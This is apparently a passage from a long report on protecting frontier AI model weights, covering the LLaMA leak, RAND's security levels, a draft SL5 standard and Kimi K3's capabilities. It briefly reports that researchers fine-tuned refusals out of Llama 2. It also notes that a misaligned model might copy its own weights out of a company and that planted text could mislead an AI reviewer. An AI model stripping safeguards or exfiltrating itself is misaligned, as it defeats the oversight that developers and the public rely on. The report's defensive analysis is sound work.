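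Under this arrangement, OpenAI could give more people access to GPT-3 and later remove some of them. With GPT-2, a serious problem discovered in August 2019 could have stopped the November release but could not have undone the August one. OpenAI gave the example of state-backed hackers who had used its later models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, to help with cyberattacks. Working with Microsoft, it detected the hackers and disrupted their operations, which it could not have done if it had published the weights.

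The commercial and safety reasons both favoured the API, so we can't tell from the decision alone how much each counted. Together they gave OpenAI a lasting reason to guard its weights, because it was now selling access to them. The company still told the agency that today's frontier capabilities would eventually spread widely. It suggested that a developer with a dangerous model could limit access for a time while the operators of critical infrastructure prepared, much as Anthropic did with Mythos in 2026.

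### LLaMA and its copies

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, and tried to share the weights with researchers while keeping them from the public. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presents the release as a way to let researchers without large computing facilities study such models. Anyone in academia, government, civil society or an industrial laboratory could apply for access. Meta decided case by case, and its licence allowed only noncommercial research. Successful applicants downloaded their own copies of the weights.

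The restriction lasted about a week. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of the model, according to *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, a Verge report that a forum member reposted. A torrent lets people download pieces of a file from one another, so the owner has no central server to shut down. The largest version would take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop's drive. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* traced the link to the message board 4chan, where members soon claimed to be running LLaMA on their own machines. It described the leak as the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public.

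In June, US Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak. Their letter mentions people who used LLaMA to write dating profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. It also mentions Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers made by fine-tuning LLaMA to follow instructions and then took offline because it gave false and troubling answers. Alpaca may well not have depended on the leak, since academics could get the weights from Meta.

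The senators were more worried about what might come next. ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and needing money, but LLaMA wrote it. The senators accused Meta of failing to assess the risk of a leak that it should have foreseen, and asked how many researchers it had approved and whether it had considered giving them API access instead. They also acknowledged that full access to a model allows research that a closed service does not. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science.

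On 18 July Meta released Llama 2 free of charge for commercial use. Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) describes a policy that forbade using the model to break the law or to harass or defraud people. Robison's *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (2023) reports that the licence also had a clause aimed at Meta's largest rivals. Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 150,000 download requests in the first week, compared with just over 100,000 for the first LLaMA in nearly five months.

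There is little evidence that the leak pushed Meta into openness. Meta had been publishing AI research and software for a decade, and its chief AI scientist had said that open models were key to its commercial success. The leak probably made the decision to be open easier, since it had shown how much people wanted to build on LLaMA and had few bad consequences for Meta beyond the senators' letter.

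### Secrets with thousands of holders

Jeffrey Ladish, who helped build Anthropic's security team and now runs the research group Palisade, told Filan in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* that the leak was predictable. If a company gives the weights to thousands of researchers, someone is likely to leak them, and he thought Meta probably knew this.

Suppose each person who has a copy independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance (an invented figure) of leaking it in the first few weeks. The chance of a leak is then about 5 per cent with 50 holders, 63 per cent with 1,000, and over 99 per cent with 5,000. Better vetting would lower the individual risk, but to bring the total for 5,000 people down to 5 per cent, Meta would have had to find recipients about a hundredth as likely to leak.

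A company's staff are also likely to be more reliable than the average outside recipient. An employee who leaks the weights risks losing their career and being prosecuted, and has to get the file out of a building or network that the employer can monitor. A researcher who has downloaded LLaMA already has the file on a machine that Meta can't monitor, and may think that sharing it is good for the world. Brundage thinks a company can keep most of its staff away from the weights, but Meta couldn't do the same with these researchers, because the purpose of the release was to let outsiders examine the weights.

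OpenAI shared the full GPT-2 with selected partners from May 2019, and in August it reported that nobody had yet publicly released a model of that size. GPT-3 was more valuable than GPT-2, and its weights had not leaked to the public by March 2023, if Vice was right that LLaMA was the first such case. So a few trusted holders can keep a model off the public internet for months or years, though this doesn't rule out secret theft by a government.

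The LLaMA leak is poor evidence for Zuckerberg's later argument that closed models are easy to steal, because nobody is known to have broken into Meta. The company gave out copies and relied on a licence to stop them from spreading. The case mainly shows that a licence can do little to contain a model once many people have the file.

### What carries over to stronger models

Two students replicated GPT-2 with $50,000 of donated computing, but they could not do the same for a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Only a few companies and governments can, so they could conceivably agree to withhold such models. But that agreement would be as fragile as the informal one of 2019, because it would still fail as soon as one capable group decided to publish.

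Few developers have copied GPT-2's timetable. Commey notes that the weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss came out the day the models were announced, and that Kimi K3's came out 11 days after its announcement. Solaiman estimates that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so 11 days allows little more than quick tests.

GPT-2 and LLaMA caused no catastrophe, but this is little evidence about the danger of releasing weights, because both models were too weak to cause one whoever held them. Ladish's group fine-tuned the refusals out of Llama 2's chat models for at most a few hundred dollars. The altered model would answer anything, including how to make anthrax, but Ladish said it wasn't smart enough to help much with many of these tasks.

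Jack Clark, who helped announce GPT-2 at OpenAI, looked back on the decision in 2024, when people could train a model of its class for about $20. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his conclusion that someone can be right about what AI will make possible and still have little chance of predicting when.

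## RAND's security levels and how well frontier companies protect their weights

OpenAI chose to publish GPT-2, and Meta gave LLaMA to outside researchers before it leaked, so neither case shows how well a company could keep out a determined thief. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), provides the usual measure of that. It defines five classes of attacker and five matching levels of protection, SL1 to SL5, and draws on interviews with 32 people, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists.

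### Five classes of attacker

RAND ranks attackers by the people, time and money they commit to a single operation. The budgets it lists are upper limits, and the kinds of attacker it names are only examples.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
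| 3 | Crime syndicate, terrorist organisation or company insider | 10 | Months | $1 million | SL3 |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| 5 | One of the most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

A gang with the people and money listed in the fourth row would count as class 4 even without state backing. Insiders and crime syndicates are both in class 3 because defending against either takes about the same investment, although the measures differ. The top cyber powers can run class 4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve class 5 operations for a handful of targets.

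The budgets can overstate what a theft would cost a state, because a state that has already found a secret flaw in a common program can use it against several targets. RAND therefore warns against judging a system safe just because breaking into it from scratch would be expensive. In the condition for theft given earlier, *pV* > *C*, a state's *C* is only the added cost of one more operation.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

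RAND lists 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal weights, and attackers have used the vast majority of them on real systems. They fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- misusing people's login credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the main defences altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- reaching data or networks that are hard to get at, including isolated ones
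- physical entry, up to a military takeover
- attacks through suppliers
- recruiting, bribing or coercing people

The experts scored how feasible each attack would be for each class, assuming a target with only basic protection. According to RAND's announcement of the report, an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state might have more than an 80 per cent chance. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for states, so a company that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

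A thief needs only one working route. If each of the nine categories independently offered a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be 37 per cent, and closing one category completely would lower it only to 34 per cent. This is why RAND says that extra spending on software security cannot make up for carelessness about bribery or spare copies of the weights.

### What each level adds

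SL1 is roughly what a company gets by using a large cloud provider and following standard advice. Staff log in with a second proof of identity, update their software fairly often and keep a record of who opens sensitive files. At SL2 the company applies industry best practice everywhere. It keeps weights only on servers, encrypts them when moving them, tracks copies and has outsiders review its defences. SL2 does not cover threats from the company's own staff, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks remaining at that level.

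SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders. The company gathers all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and gives fewer people access to them. Those people work through software that lets them use the model but makes the weights hard to copy. The company also requires its suppliers to meet its own security standard, and assumes that an attacker already has some unexpected access.

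At SL4, the company relies on hardware as well as software to protect the weights. Hardware limits how much data can leave the machines that hold them. Confidential computing, which keeps data in a protected part of the chip during processing, guards the weights against someone who controls the rest of the machine. The security team can refuse to weaken security when other staff want to work faster, and the company vets its investors.

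SL5 requires a company to keep its weights on a completely isolated network, except for those in use to serve customers. Everyone who comes near the weights must be supervised, and hardware and software must come only from the company itself or from extremely reliable suppliers. The protection has to match what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence.

RAND also asks for more independent layers of defence at each higher level: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had an 80 per cent chance of getting through any one layer, they would get through two layers 64 per cent of the time, four 41 per cent and eight 17 per cent. At 50 per cent per layer, they would get through all eight only 0.4 per cent of the time. But these figures hold only if the layers are independent, and four layers that the same administrator can switch off count as only one.

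RAND's May 2024 report recommended seven measures that companies should take first. They included keeping copies of the weights in only a few places, cutting the number of people with access, preparing for disloyal staff and adopting confidential computing. Companies had not widely adopted any of the seven at the time, though RAND thought all were feasible within a year. That timeline was optimistic for confidential computing, which the report itself describes as not yet ready for production use.

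### The draft standard for SL5

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has since tried to work out what companies would need to build. It published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026. Its acknowledgements include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, who do not necessarily endorse all of it.

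The draft adds requirements to ten of the families of security controls, such as access control and personnel security, in a catalogue from NIST, the US standards institute. It covers only the measures that take years to prepare. It is meant to enable companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. A company that waited until it had a dangerous model could not do this, because secure buildings take years to plan and chipmakers need years to add security features to their products.

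Under the draft, a company would train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit in enclaves on that network, each inside a single building. Only code that the company had tested and cryptographically signed could run there. Each enclave would have a physical limit on the data leaving it, which would hold even if every other defence failed. Staff would have to carry larger amounts of data out on encrypted storage devices.

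The buildings would have no wireless equipment, no windows except where safety codes require them, and shielding to stop electronic signals from escaping. Two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times, and everyone without that clearance would need an escort. The chips would decrypt the weights only internally, so someone who controlled the host computer would see nothing useful. Thiergart and colleagues found that current chips fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still rely on the host's processor for part of their protection, and the makers of commercial chips do not plan for physical attacks.

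Three large problems remain unsolved. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without the government's legal powers and intelligence. Nobody can reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has designed to corrupt a model. It is also unclear whether any encrypted long-distance link can withstand attack by a state. If none can, a company that spreads one training run over several data centres may have to train at a single site instead, or send results between sites by courier, perhaps once a day.

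### The cost in money, speed and convenience

Like Brundage and Aschenbrenner, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, thinks companies will not protect their models well enough without the government's help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort led from the White House, covering software, hardware, staff, buildings and shared services such as counterintelligence. US intelligence and military agencies would attack important AI systems every quarter as an exercise, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and deception.

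The most expensive part is a highly secure data centre. Nevo would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that could run models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, these sites could also hold a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with companies. By comparison, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A leading company could perhaps afford such a site, but it would have much less money left for everything else.

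The loss of speed may matter more. AI researchers normally write a few lines of code, run them, check the result and revise. The draft standard forbids this inside the enclaves, where all code must be tested and signed before it runs. Staff and AI models could still run quick experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the isolated network. The slowdown would therefore mainly affect work that touches the weights directly, such as training and studying a model's inner workings, and safety researchers do a good deal of that work.

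Nevo and the task force both want the tools for SL5 to be ready so that a company or government can choose to use them later. Neither asks companies to adopt SL5 now, which avoids most of the slowdown at first, but somebody will still have to decide when to adopt it. If the leading company is only a few months ahead, a six-month changeover could erase its lead, so it will be tempted to decide that its latest model doesn't yet need the protection. It would be better to leave that decision to an outside body or a rule written beforehand.

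### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. Its sources were two people familiar with the matter, according to the Greek news site Protothema. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says that Reuters could not verify the report. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times on the record that neither was fully at SL3. She said this was well below what it would take to stop a state like China.

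According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August risk report that its measures were not enough against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques. The company added that no leading developer had reached the level required. Anthropic told the Financial Times that countering advanced state hackers needed more investment, and that protecting the strongest models was a national security matter that required companies and government to work together. OpenAI replied that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

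Anthropic had aimed for roughly SL3. Its security standard, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, covers attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and states that use broad, untargeted methods. It does not cover states that develop new attacks for a particular victim, and Anthropic said it expected to need a higher standard later. Other companies had promised less. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

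RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations in class 3, so a company that reached SL3 would probably keep its weights from them. Hendrycks and colleagues gave this goal priority over stopping a superpower. OpenAI and Anthropic appear close to stopping terrorists, though their "slightly below" rating leaves some doubt. They are two levels short of stopping a state that makes the theft a top priority, so Howard and Zuckerberg were right about that threat.

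Both companies are trying to improve. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reported that OpenAI vetted staff more strictly and tightened its control of sensitive information in 2025. In an essay at the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company now trained sensitive models on isolated computer clusters to make their weights harder to steal. Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and had delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks.

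A spokesman presented the delay as one of Anthropic's steps to strengthen security, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli report. But Amodei's essay, as UA.News summarises it, says the delay was also meant to make the model's behaviour fit human values more closely. The six weeks therefore reflect caution in general, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the delay was to protect the weights.

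Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do a lot more and that the government should require it. Congress has so far mostly asked companies for information. In April 2026 the Office of Senator Banks (2026) announced letters to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The letters asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese theft of their models, how they dealt with insider threats, and whether they had a policy of reporting detected threats to the government.

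### Why few known thefts are weak evidence

Despite these apparently weak defences, in 2024 RAND counted only one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked and could not be recovered. It cited LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. The accounts of the Financial Times report mention no evidence that Chinese hackers have taken weights from OpenAI or Anthropic.

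RAND's interviews help explain why this is not very reassuring. Skilled state hackers usually stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them, and many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public. The victim may not know either, since copying a file leaves the original in place, and a company that does discover a theft has a reason to keep it quiet, because the news could worry customers and investors.

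The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no state has stolen frontier weights. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that such a theft has happened, and a 20 per cent chance that the public would have learned of it if it had. Having heard of none, they should lower their estimate only to about 26 per cent. The lack of reports is good evidence that no frontier company's secret model has leaked openly, because the public would almost certainly notice if anyone could download it.

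Other kinds of organisation have lost secrets after spending heavily to protect them. RAND's examples include US intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and the Iranian nuclear programme. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* adds recent Chinese breaches of Microsoft and the US State Department. These cases show that states have the skill to steal well-protected secrets, but not that anyone has used it on model weights. A state may prefer to steal research ideas, which are much smaller than weights, or to train its own model.

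### Whether weights in daily use can be safe from a state

RAND's experts largely agreed about how to stop amateurs and ordinary professionals, but disagreed deeply about how to stop states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a class 5 operation. RAND took a position in between. It did not think off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could currently protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, but it thought better equipment might.

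Much of the disagreement arises because people have to use the weights. If a company only had to store the weights, it could lock them in a vault with no network connection, and a thief would have to get someone into the building. But companies earn money from a model by having it answer millions of questions from the internet, and every answer comes from a machine that holds the weights. RAND's version of SL5 makes an exception for models in public use and calls for research into sealed devices that could run a model without exposing its weights.

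The experts also disagreed about limiting the rate at which data leaves these machines. Some considered it an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate use, while others considered it ineffective and very disruptive. They may have had different scales in mind. Suppose, with invented figures, that one machine writes 5,000 tokens a second for its users, at about four bytes each, which comes to 1.7 gigabytes a day. If outgoing data were limited to that rate, a thief who took over all of the machine's output would need about two and a half years to remove a file the size of Kimi K3's weights.

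A popular service might use 1,000 such machines, whose ordinary answers would together exceed the size of that file in a day. A thief who could hide stolen data in one per cent of the traffic would need about three months. A limit therefore works very well for a small enclave of researchers. For a large public service it delays the theft, which is useful only if the company is likely to detect the thief within those months.

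The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few tens at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. The draft SL5 standard requires two people for the most sensitive operations, which limits the damage any one person can do, but it acknowledges that private vetting may not stop a recruit whom a foreign intelligence service has prepared for years. Brundage's example of the private keys that authenticate websites is less encouraging than it looks, because a small device can hold such a key and use it without revealing it, whereas a frontier model fills the memory of whole racks of chips.

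Thiergart and colleagues avoid the problem of public use by limiting their isolated network to training and internal use. They are mainly considering a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself, and they expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The company could then keep that model at SL5 and sell access to weaker ones from ordinary data centres.

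This makes the strongest model much harder to steal, but also harder for outsiders to examine. Kokotajlo wanted at least ten thousand outside researchers to test a company's best internal models through an API, and a network with no outside connections can't offer one. The company would have to bring researchers into the secure buildings, where clearance rules would allow only a small number, or run a second copy of the model with weaker protection. A government that required SL5 would therefore need to arrange for independent inspectors at the same time.

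### AI that finds software flaws

RAND's classes assume that an operation's skill depends on how many experts it employs, but AI is weakening that link. In September 2026 Anthropic said that AI now let lone operators run the kind of hacking campaigns that used to require a state (Riley 2026, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*). By RAND's definitions, one person with the capacity of a hundred experts belongs in class 4. A company can therefore keep every SL3 measure in place and still lose its protection against criminals as they become more capable.

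Nevo expects attackers to benefit first. Attackers can use a new tool the day they get it, while defenders have to test it, get approval and then install repairs on systems that people depend on. The Financial Times opinion article *China's own Mythos is coming* argues instead that a defender who has the better model first can find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. It put China's best models about seven months behind the leading American ones. Frontier companies are unusually well placed to use such a lead because they have their own strongest models before anyone else.

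Anthropic appears to be doing this. Amodei wrote that the company had dealt with more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems and was gradually replacing other firms' software with its own. Fixing a flaw closes it to every attacker at once. If the company fixed a random 90 per cent of its flaws, an attack already prepared around three separate flaws would have a one in a thousand chance of still working. In practice the intruder's odds are better, because states hold on to the flaws that are hardest to find and can use AI to look for new ones.

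Companies also depend on software they cannot fix themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, described how security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its staff chat service, through flaws in other companies' products. Such access falls far short of stealing weights, but it can reveal research ideas and show an intruder whom to target next. People can also still be bribed or threatened, however secure the software becomes. As AI makes software harder to break into, a state has more reason to target staff and suppliers, where RAND's experts agreed least about what an attacker could do.

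Companies now give AI models some of the access they used to give only to staff, so a model can be an insider threat. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could plant text or code to mislead an AI that reviews software, and that a model with bad aims of its own might try to copy its weights out of the building. Many of the defences against foreign spies would also work against such a model, because isolation, signed code and limits on outgoing data apply no matter who is trying to take the weights. The first draft has no measures aimed specifically at misaligned models, though later versions probably will.

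AI may also weaken the encryption that every level above SL1 depends on. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Anyone who stole the models behind those discoveries might be able to repeat the discoveries, which makes the weights more valuable to a spy agency without making them any better protected. Foreign agencies may also be recording encrypted traffic now in the hope of reading it later. This threatens diplomatic secrets more than weights, because a stolen model loses much of its value once newer ones overtake it.

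## Kimi K3: near-frontier capability without a known theft of weights

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and 11 days later it published the weights. On many tests K3 came close to the best models American companies were selling, and on some it beat them. American officials have accused Moonshot of training on the answers of American models, but Moonshot is not known to have used stolen weights to build K3.

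### Results against the closed models of July 2026

During those 11 days people could use K3 only through a hosted service. The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open AI model* pointed out that no outsider could yet confirm its size or reproduce its scores. K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than the 1.6 trillion of its nearest open-weight competitor, DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 did real work.

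The model card from Moonshot AI compares K3 with the leading closed models on several dozen tests, including these:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| SWE-Marathon (long programming tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions, no tools) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
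| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |
| AA-Briefcase (office work, rated as in chess) | 1548 | 1583 | 1495 | 1354 |

K3 beat Opus 4.8 on all nine coding tests on the card, GPT-5.6 Sol on seven and Fable 5 on three. It did worse on the hardest academic questions. On AA-Briefcase, which uses chess-style ratings, Fable 5 leads K3 by 35 points, meaning judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 55 per cent of the time.

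At least one of K3's wins is doubtful. On SWE-Marathon, Fable 5 hit what Moonshot calls fallbacks on 35 per cent of the tasks, which Moonshot acknowledges may have lowered Fable 5's score. Moonshot also ran K3 with its own coding software on several tests, though this seems to have mattered little on DeepSWE, where K3 scored 67.3 with the official leaderboard's software.

Outside rankings broadly support Moonshot's claims. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that K3 came fourth in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. By September, K3 was only tenth on an index of more practical tasks, which the newer Claude Opus 5 led, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese report on work by the analyst firm RedMonk.

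Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that K3, unlike DeepSeek's R1, was not a discount substitute for closed models. It was still cheaper than the best of them, at about half the cost of Opus 4.8 and a third that of Fable 5, according to RedMonk.

### Where K3 trailed

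K3 was much weaker at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it before the weights came out and published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

In one test, ExploitBench, a model tries to turn each of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. Partial progress earns credit. K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of the 24 per cent scored by GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that had been the best open-weight model at hacking until then. But K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine, while the most capable models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

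The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it a way in.

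These scores probably understate how useful K3 is to a criminal compared with its American rivals. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic has to get past those safeguards. K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards, and anyone with the weights could remove them.

### Downloading K3 and using it

Anyone can download K3, but few can run it well. Renting the 64 accelerators Moonshot recommends would cost about $5 million a year at Runpod's prices. Commey therefore counts someone as having effective access to K3 only once they have both the weights and the hardware.

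An attacker needs to serve only one user, though, and can rent a single eight-chip B300 machine for about $12,000 a week. That is slightly more than the budget RAND assumes for a lone professional hacker and about one per cent of the budget it assumes for a crime syndicate. The hardware K3 needs puts it out of reach of hobbyists and of anyone who wants to run a large service cheaply, but does little to stop an organised gang that needs the model for one operation.

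People without the hardware to run K3 can use it through a company that hosts it, but that company supervises their use. To avoid that, they have to rent or buy the chips, and a cloud provider may ask who they are.

### How far open-weight models lag

AISI made its main estimate of the gap just before K3's weights came out, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It looked for earlier closed models that did about as well as the two open-weight models most likely to be the best at hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The gap is the time between the release dates of the matched closed and open models.

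AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each attempted five times, ranging from tasks suited to a technical beginner to tasks that need ten years' experience. On these, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. The second kind was longer attacks on simulated networks, including the 32-step attack that K3 later faced. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. These two results give the estimate of four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

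The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. V4-Pro did worse than the Opus models on the network, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models elsewhere, so the real costs may differ.

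AISI lists several reasons for caution. It probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It had fewer network simulations than short tasks and trusts them less, and it could not tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. GLM-5.2 matched the closed frontier as it stood in February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and open models may take longer to match those.

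Later evidence on hacking fits that worry. In October the research group Epoch AI found in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, was six to seven months behind. That is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two groups used different tests, so it doesn't prove that the gap has widened.

The gap in general ability is smaller. Epoch AI (2026) put it at an average of four months for the best open-weight models released between January and May. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures. It measures the time between the release of a model's weights and the earlier date when a closed model that people could use first reached the same score.

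| Source | Published | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Leading open models | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | Leading open models | 4 months |
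| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

K3.1 Pro is an improved K3 whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November. Its lag was 64 days then and had grown to 93 by 3 December, because 29 days had passed and no open-weight model had overtaken it. The lag therefore fluctuates with each release.

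Public tests may overstate the capabilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten where they were private. A likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Benchmarks also suit the models of a particular period, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging models from different years by one fixed set of tests.

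Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in November that the gap could grow to nine months, because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips elsewhere in Asia and American companies had made their models harder to distil. It cited reports that Z.ai had delayed releases for lack of chips. On a newer version of the Artificial Analysis index, K3.1 Pro scored 47 against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Raschka's figure of 64 days, from the same month, is evidence against a growing gap, so the forecast is plausible but far from established.

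The lag may not matter much to someone with a particular job to do, since a model only has to be good enough for that job. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. A criminal gang likewise doesn't need the best model at hacking to break into the computers of badly run small businesses.

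### Building a substitute

Howard's second route to a powerful model was to train one, and Moonshot did so. The company designed new components for K3 that, by its own figures, made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for its previous model, Kimi K2. One of them raised efficiency by about 25 per cent for less than 2 per cent in extra cost. K3.1 Pro, which is the same size as K3, then scored 3.5 points higher on a Japanese finance test, and *JFinBench* (2026) attributes the gain to further post-training. These results show that Moonshot can improve its own models, whatever else it has done.

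It also had years of published research to build on. From 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues. At that rate, a model that takes $300 million of computing today would take a little over $100 million a year later, for anyone who knew the new methods. Moonshot published a technical report and some of its infrastructure software with K3's weights, so American companies can borrow its methods too.

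People who change employers also take methods with them. A company can forbid a departing researcher to take documents, but the researcher will still remember which experiments failed, and that knowledge can save a new employer months.

### What distillation transfers

In distillation, the developer of a weaker model, the student, sends a list of prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and stores the answers. The developer then trains the student to produce those answers, adjusting its weights as in ordinary training. The teacher's owner sees only a customer sending many prompts.

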